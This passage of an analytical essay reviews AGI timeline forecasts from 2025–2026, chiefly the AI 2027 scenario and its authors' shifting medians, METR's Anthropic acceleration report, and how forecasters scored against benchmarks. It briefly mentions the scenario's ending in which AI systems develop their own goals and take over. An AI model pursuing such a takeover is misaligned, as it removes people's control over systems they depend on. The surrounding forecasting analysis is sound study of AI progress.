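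Rob Wiblin gave the fullest account in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode he recorded for the charity on 29 January 2026 (Wiblin, 2026). He said that the Metaculus date had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, and admitted that the hype early that year had run "a touch ahead of what people actually believed". The move would have been more than three and a half years if he had measured from February instead of the start of the year.

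Wiblin gave several reasons for the change:

- Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, had not made models much better at messy tasks such as booking a flight.
- More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which costs money on every question and which developers couldn't scale up again so cheaply.
- Models still didn't learn on the job as a new employee does.
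- Writing code is only part of AI research, so automating it might speed the research up only modestly.

Wiblin also said that forecasts had ended up later than they were before reasoning models existed. The predicted date was later than the 2032 forecast from May 2024, but each date was about eight years away when the forecast was made.

He himself thought fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. Listeners who had heard "AGI by 2030" ten months earlier now heard why it seemed less likely.

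In a February update to the text version, 80,000 Hours reported that timelines were "suddenly very short again" after new coding agents came out, and suggested that both the calm of October 2025 and the new excitement had gone too far. The charity removed 2030 from its announcement that month at the earliest, so the correction came just as forecasters were shortening their timelines again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin called the January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He had shortened his timeline by about a year and partly withdrew the argument about thinking time, because a Redwood Research analysis had found that AI still completed tasks for around 3% of what a person would cost.

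In mid-2026, *Why AGI could be here soon*, 80,000 Hours' introduction for recruits, still had a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030".

Todd rewrote his article in October 2026, turning the title into a question and scoring one of his own 2025 forecasts. Barring a major pause, he now puts about 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else, though he says these odds can shift by 25 points from day to day. If the first period ends with 2029, his odds again almost match those of Metaculus. Linear interpolation of its July 2026 forecast gives about 41% by then and 71% by the end of 2035, compared with Todd's 40% and 70%. His odds no longer fit the footnote on 80,000 Hours' announcement, where the charity still rates the early 2030s as more likely than the years before.

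## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a month after 80,000 Hours told recruits that AGI by 2030 was plausible, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI surpasses people in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the small nonprofit to write it. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style.

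The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its research. By January 2027 its newest system is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and the company is improving its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI. Over the rest of the year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at all tasks. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's announcement, puts the complete automation of coding in early 2027 and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in late 2027. The story has two endings, one in which AI takes over and one in which things go fairly well.

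*AI 2027* states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", but that its authors hope to start a broad public conversation about how to steer toward good outcomes. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Futures Project*, lists policymakers, researchers and the public as the group's audience. The AI 2027 website asks for donations and points readers to fellowships and courses, so the scenario is an appeal for support as well as a piece of research. The EA Forum post of *AI 2027* urged readers to share it with sceptics and people new to the subject.

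### Where the year in the title came from

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and it was still 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him that AI could do well on benchmarks and still be some way from doing the real work.

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the old year in the title because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 1 in 5 chance of moving at least that quickly.

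Lifland's median for AGI was considerably later, at 2031. His median for a superhuman coder, a system that could take over the company's programming, was 2030, three years after coding is fully automated in the scenario. The group's two forecasting models gave 2027 and 2028 for this milestone, but Lifland allowed for the possibility that they were wrong.

The title gave the most likely year, and the two authors' medians were later, by one year and, in Lifland's case, by four. Readers of Alexander's blog could learn this on the day the scenario was published. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

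AI 2027 also describes AI's rise during 2027 from research engineer to superhuman as "roughly our median guess". The phrase refers to how long that rise takes once it begins, which the authors thought could be up to five times slower or faster. A reader who had just seen the title would probably mistake the phrase for a median date.

### The events and the revisions

The authors have published dates for several events, which are easy to confuse:

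- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The superhuman coder of 2025 was a similar but somewhat stronger milestone.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

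The table combines the history in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post with the three updates that followed:

| Date | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
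| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

(The April 2026 dates for AGI apply the authors' statement that those medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.)

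Both authors moved their timelines later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In 2021, Lifland's views were close to Karnofsky's, with a median of 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were selected for short timelines. By 2024 his median was 2035, and he attributes one of his moves that year at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Forecasters rarely acknowledge this kind of social influence so frankly, and it makes forecasts within the safety community hard to treat as independent.

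Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mainly on the *time horizon* measured by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Roughly a third of his revision may therefore have come from a lower estimate of what the job requires, much as Cotra's did in 2022.

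### The August update

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. Lifland's median for an automated coder moved about six months and Kokotajlo's about seven. The update also included Halstead's first forecast, a median of January 2029.

Their favourite new method relied on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the time remaining was

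$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which ends in May 2028. The full model allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, and it gave him an earlier date.

The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody had measured well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 in an internal survey. A METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection had biased this downward. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a date of autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

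Kokotajlo gained confidence because forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been "subconsciously biased" toward confirming what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model.

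The three authors differed more about the longer term than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

Starting in August, the forecasts explicitly assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The authors had not been clear about this before, though some had already been assuming it. The change could give an author's new forecast an earlier date than their previous one even if their view of the technology had stayed the same.

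### Why all the authors moved to 2027 in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AGI, by their definition, before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's forecast shifted more, since in August he had not expected even an automated coder until 2030.

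The main reason was a report that METR had published five days before. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines their scores on many tests. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the index's rise went from roughly 15 points a year to 29.

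METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI doing research. Its answer, perhaps about 80%, was explicitly a guess. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by

$$1 + 0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7,$$

which is also the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

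The authors then projected the new pace forward in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated suggested late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI had sped up their own work suggested mid-2028. The authors also selected the simulated futures from their August model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times.

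Filtering a model this way is a reasonable response to surprising news, but it discards more than 96% of even Kokotajlo's simulations. The February date therefore comes from unusual simulations in a model that had just failed badly, for reasons the authors had not worked out. They called that part of their analysis highly preliminary and said they had accepted some risk of errors to publish quickly because the matter was urgent.

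The estimate that AI caused a speed-up of 1.7 is also sensitive to its assumptions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Using 1.4 instead of 1.9 reduces the speed-up due to AI to about 1.3. Keeping 1.9 but attributing only half of the acceleration to AI gives 1.45. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

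Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers were in a similar position in 2016, when Karnofsky based his 10% on private conversations, though METR at least took no payment from Anthropic and described what was missing. Several of the group's other projections also used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

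Other commentators agreed more readily with the direction of the change than with its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

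Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered the METR report strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. The distinction matters for the group's 35–65% estimate, which depends on both automated research and rapid progress from there to AGI within 2027.

A more basic objection is that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from a similar index with internal data on the research tasks that OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If AI's performance on messy work improves much more slowly than its test scores, the projections to 2027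 are too early. The objection applies less to the employees' reports of uplift, which concern real work, but those reports gave the latest of the dates and may be too optimistic anyway.

The November update appealed for action much more openly than the scenario had, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The authors' forecast assumes no such slowdown, so it would remain untested if the appeal succeeded.

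### Against the other forecasts in April 2025

How far the scenario was ahead of other forecasts when it came out depends on whether one uses the title or the authors' medians:

| Latest forecast available | 50% year | Title, read as a median | Kokotajlo, 2028 | Lifland, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI, February 2025 | 2030 | 3 years ahead | 2 years ahead | 1 year behind |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 2041 | 14 years ahead | 13 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
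| AI researchers, HLMI, October 2023 | 2047 | 20 years ahead | 19 years ahead | 16 years ahead |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | 2060 | 33 years ahead | 32 years ahead | 29 years ahead |

Only the Metaculus forecast was recent. The group's definition of AGI is probably harder to meet than Metaculus's four tests, even though one of them requires assembling a model car, so Kokotajlo clearly had a shorter timeline than Metaculus users. Lifland's timeline was about the same as theirs or a little shorter.

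*AI 2027* was less extreme as a probability than its title, which seemed bold to nearly everyone. Alexander's description implies about a 20% chance of events moving that fast. A straight line through the February Metaculus forecast gives about a 33% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and AI researchers had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. These forecasts cover different events, and *AI 2027* ends with something far beyond what the Metaculus tests require. Still, a claim of a 20% chance by the end of 2027 would have seemed bold to an AI researcher and fairly ordinary to a Metaculus user.

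### Against the other forecasts in spring 2026

By April 2026 the other forecasts were much fresher, which makes this the better comparison:

| Forecast | 50% date | Kokotajlo, about mid-2029 | Lifland, about mid-2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI, March | September 2032 | 3 years ahead | 1 year behind |
| Safety leaders, February | 2033 | 4 years ahead | level |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | 2047 | 18 years ahead | 14 years ahead |
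| LEAP experts, April–May | 2050 | 21 years ahead | 17 years ahead |

(The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the experts' date is about 2057.)

The safety leaders' date of 2033 covers most physical jobs, which the AI Futures Project leaves out. One leader estimated that counting only desk work would move the date to between 2030 and 2032. Kokotajlo's date would then be one to three years earlier than the field's, and Lifland's one to three years later. The difference in definitions would therefore explain up to three of the four years between Kokotajlo and the other leaders.

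They explain much less of the gap with LEAP. Both definitions cover desk work and set a very high standard, though the AI Futures Project would also count a system that was too expensive or too secret to meet LEAP's definition. That difference could plausibly add a few years to LEAP's dates. LEAP's panelists may also have allowed for regulation or a pause, which some of the AI Futures authors left out.

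One of LEAP's other questions removes the problem of definitions, because it uses METR's benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo expected of METR's time horizon, it would reach eight hours after

$$4\times\log_2\frac{8}{1.5}\approx 10 \text{ months},$$

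in early 2027. Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months gives a date only about a month later. The median expert on LEAP said 2030, so on an identical event the experts were about three years behind both authors. That is real disagreement about the pace of progress.

The superforecasters predicted 2028 for the same benchmark, about a year after the date Kokotajlo's figures imply. But they then expected nearly two more decades before AGI, while Kokotajlo expected a little over two years. Most of their disagreement therefore concerns what happens after AI has mastered long programming tasks. Kokotajlo thought such systems would soon speed up AI research, and his April medians put AGI about a year after the automated coder. A superforecaster who doubts that speedup can accept nearly everything in the first half of *AI 2027* and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

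### How newspapers reported the later dates

In late 2025 and early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that some of the articles compared the old most likely year with newer medians and implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. It also complained that four newspapers presented forecasts made with Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's.

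In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, four years apart. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028, and his most likely year had moved by one, from 2027 to 2028. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's 2035 would mix up the two men's forecasts and give a delay of eight years.

The newspapers were right that he had moved his forecast later, and the group had made some of their mistakes easy to make. Its forecasting website showed results from Lifland's assumptions by default until after the articles came out, though the page had a note explaining this. The group also conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. In the comments on the post, the AI Futures Project said it had written to every publication. Only one replied, denying any error.

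The group disclosed its revisions in both directions but gave more prominence to the earlier dates than to the later ones. Kokotajlo announced his moves to the end of 2029 and then to 2030 in short posts on social media. A long post in December 2025 introduced the model behind the later dates, and the January post listed every median the two authors could trace, including the ones that had moved later. The regular updates began in April 2026, when the news had begun to favor earlier dates, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The November post was more emphatic than anything the group had published about the later dates. Its title put the intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All", and, according to 凤凰网, Kokotajlo shared the post saying that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

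Some of the difference is defensible, because a group that thinks AI may soon be out of control has more reason to publish a warning quickly than a reassurance. But someone who noticed only the most prominent announcements would have heard "2027" in April 2025 and again in November 2026, and might have missed that between those dates, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had reached the end of 2030.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

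One defence of the title is that a scenario isn't a forecast. The authors wrote that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures", and nobody expects a story of that length to come true in every detail. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely answers to large questions, such as timelines and government involvement, and then had to invent specifics that were individually improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story.

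This is a good defence of the details. If a story contains ten independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is under 3%, so a critic who finds one wrong has shown very little.

It doesn't work for the date, which Lifland says was one of the things the team tried to get right. The authors also called the story their "best guess", said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and announced it as a scenario forecast. They have since compared it with events, as in Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and used the result to adjust their timelines. Since they judge the scenario as a forecast themselves, critics may do so too.

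*AI 2027* may also show faster progress than its authors expected because they wrote it forward, one period at a time. Suppose AGI requires three more advances, one after another, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four (the numbers are invented). A writer who picks the most likely outcome at each stage will show AGI arriving after three years. But the chance of finishing in three years is only 12.5%, the most likely total is four years, and the median is six. The story is faster because it leaves out the possible delays at every stage. The authors could therefore consider each step in *AI 2027* the most likely one and still, like Lifland, expect AGI four years after 2027.

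## How the pitches and the forecasts fared against events

The dates in the pitches also need comparing with what AI went on to do, because a date earlier than the experts' is a mistake only if theirs is closer to the truth. If AGI arrives in 2031, an organization that said 2030 will have served its readers far better than one that quoted the researchers' 2047.

Most of the AGI forecasts can't be scored yet. Of those compared so far, only one has passed its median date, the date by which forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI. In 2023, Metaculus users gave a median of January 2026 for weak AGI, and the question was still open in July 2026. That forecast was too early, but even a well-judged median is too early half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of bias. Most of the evidence comes from predictions of smaller events by the same kinds of forecasters.

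### Milestones in the researcher surveys

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk checked them in 2023. Six had come sooner than the researchers' median date and six later. AI learned to write simple Python code in 2021, five years early, and to transcribe accented speech as well as a person in 2022, four years early. But the researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and by 2023 it could do none of these.

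The 2022 survey did much worse. By Asterisk's count, nine milestones came sooner than researchers expected and none came later. This tally exaggerates the problem, because the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024 and no milestone could have been late in 2023.

The size of the errors is better evidence. Eight of the nine events happened before the researchers' 90% ranges began. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would reach World Series level at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

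Asterisk reports that the 2022 survey forecast AI writing simple Python code in 2025, while 80,000 Hours reports the forecast as 2027. Both dates were too late, since Asterisk's table shows AI doing this before the survey began.

Asterisk suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for a fairly hard task, regardless of the current year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years that a fixed wait would imply. This habit would make researchers' forecasts look accurate when progress is slow and far too late when it speeds up. It explains the HLMI answers less well, since that date stayed at about 2060 over the same six years.

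### The mathematics forecast

The researchers' largest known miss is their December 2024 estimate that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

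Other forecasters did a little better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That is about 4% a year if spread evenly over the period, and the event happened within about a year of the survey.

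People who argue for short timelines failed to predict it too. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it a fantasy.

### Todd's review of forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts by several groups, and his own, against the events of the previous 18 months. Many of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025. His measures include FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The experts' figure for LiveCodeBench Pro comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

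| Measure | Others expected | Todd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | less than Todd, mostly | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 (experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
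| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026, for frontier AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(LEAP's survey of 20 April 2026 still gave the time horizon as 1.5 hours, so the three-hour figure presumably belongs to a model that METR measured later.)

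Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

Todd is assessing his own outreach, since he wrote the 2025 article that told newcomers AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that nearly everyone else expected too little makes that article look better, and he chose which forecasts to include. However, he recorded his LEAP forecasts before the results came in. He reports that two of the five outcomes fell outside his ranges, both because his forecasts were too low, and that his revenue forecast may prove too high.

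The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Soon after its panelists answered, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard programming problems, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. In an earlier paper, the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

One reader of the Institute's post thought the programming result was less impressive than it sounds, because the hard set contains only 15 problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts were predicting about two correct answers. GPT-5.2 got five, so they still underestimated progress, but only by about three problems. Before GPT-5.2 came out, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

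All five measures in the table were higher than most forecasters expected. One unexpectedly good model raises benchmark scores and revenue together, so as evidence of biased forecasts, the five misses are closer to one or two independent ones. If the forecasts were unbiased and the measures independent, all five would be this high about 3% of the time, and the chance is greater when the measures rise together.

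Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended low scores in a straight line. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line reaches 8% a year later, but a score that keeps doubling every six months reaches 16%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned tally of prominent predictions, counts one success in five, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five hand-picked predictions prove little, and the tally counts a prediction as a failure whether it came true a few months late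 or was wrong by decades.

### A group that was about right

Not everyone underestimated progress. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Their views were close to those in the pitches. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly.

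| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
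| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' year-ahead forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd answered later and with more evidence, but predicted a lower score for a date twelve months after theirs. As a group, people with short timelines forecast these benchmarks well, while the broader LEAP panel underestimated the pace of progress on the benchmarks Todd reports.

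Within the group, however, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as the rest. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a narrow test because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. It compares people who gave dates such as 2028 with people who gave dates such as 2035, and hardly anyone in the survey shared the timelines of a typical AI researcher or superforecaster.

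AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 forecasters, and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st. These are good results, though they cover only staff who agreed to be named. The three had expected too much progress on the questions where they did worst compared with other forecasters.

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are scored. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon at 50% success had not reached eight hours, as it could have if progress that year had been very fast. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but there had been no large jump. Scored at the end of 2025, forecasts with short timelines look about right or slightly too fast. Todd's score includes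 most of 2026, when progress was faster, so nearly everyone's forecasts look too slow.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded AI 2027, the best-known scenario, which they co-wrote. They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 0.5 means events moved half as fast as in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%.

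The individual grades vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the story's $18 billion. But the SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the story. In the story, an AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to go from $300 billion to $500 billion, so by this simple measure events moved at a third of the story's pace.

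The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The February estimate was 58–66% when the authors averaged by category, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on coding time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical path from the authors' 2025 model, and 66% as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

If events keep moving at a fraction $k$ of the story's pace, an event set $t$ months after April 2025 in the story would happen $t/k$ months after that date. In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between about January and December 2027, or months 21 to 32. At 90% of the story's pace, this period would begin in March 2027 and end in the spring of 2028. At 70%, it would begin in October 2027 and end in early 2029.

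The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. AGI would arrive in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median at publication, if events moved at about 80% of the story's pace. It would arrive in 2031, Lifland's median, at about 40% of that pace. The researchers' median of 2047, which is for a harder event, corresponds to only 12%. So far, progress fits Kokotajlo's date best.

The pace could still change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the later stages, but AI's own contribution to research could speed them up. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was already five months ahead of the story, though that estimate is less certain than a revenue figure or a benchmark score.

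### From milestones to AGI dates

Fast progress on benchmarks is a reason to expect AGI earlier, but how strong a reason depends on whether fast benchmarks would also be likely if AGI were far away. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if AGI is near})}{P(\text{evidence if AGI is far})}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, or odds of 1 to 4. They think AI had a 60% chance of reaching 94% on FrontierMath by 2026 if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Seeing that score should double their odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Someone who thinks the score was equally likely in both cases should stay at 20%.

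Epoch AI uses the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil to show that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late, if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what AGI needs. Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The AI Futures Project notes that if a group that expected HLMI in 2030 forecast benchmarks accurately, that would "naively" put the world on track for that date.

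The mathematics result shows why the inference is difficult. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem three years after HLMI. OpenAI's agents have already produced a computer-checked solution to one, while many human jobs remain. The respondents therefore had the order wrong, and one can't correct their other dates simply by subtracting 28 years. Asterisk found the same weakness in the 2022 survey, where the order in which experts expected AI to master tasks barely correlated with the actual order.

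Economic data give less support to early dates. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

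Small economic effects are only weak evidence against AGI by 2030, because most people who expect AGI that early also predicted them. If small effects by 2026 were 80% likely given AGI by 2030 and 95% likely otherwise, observing them would lower the 33% probability in the example to 30%. Small effects in 2029 would be much stronger evidence.

AI revenue exceeded even the forecasts of people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which counts against the view of sceptics who say that AI is impressive but not useful. Still, $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output, and customers may be paying for AI that helps with many tasks but replaces few workers.

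Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host whom Epoch AI quotes, had summed up this objection by saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive the following year. These revised views are still forecasts, so they can't show that the early pitches were right.

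### Which claims the record favors

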